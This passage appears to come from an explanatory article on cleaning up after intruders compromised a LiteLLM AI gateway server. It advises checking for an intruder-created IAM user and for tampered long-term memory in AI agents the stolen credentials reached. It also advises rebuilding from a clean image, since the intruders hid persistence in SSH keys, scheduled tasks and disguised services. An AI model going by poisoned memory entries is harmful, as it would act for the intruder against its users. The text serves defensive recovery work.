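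The customer also has to look for access that the intruder created, which after 13 June meant checking whether the new IAM user existed. If the gateway's credentials gave access to AI agents with long-term memory, the customer has to check that memory too.

Finally, the customer builds a new server from a clean image instead of repairing the old one. The intruders in Microsoft's LiteLLM case left not only their SSH key but also scheduled tasks and programs named like system services, and they marked some folders so that an ordinary delete command would fail. An administrator cleaning up by hand could easily have missed something.

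The new server must not have the old weakness, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows how the intruder got in, as in June. The customer would have to close every plausible route before reconnecting the gateway, by blocking public access to SSH, installing a fixed version of LiteLLM and using none of the old credentials.
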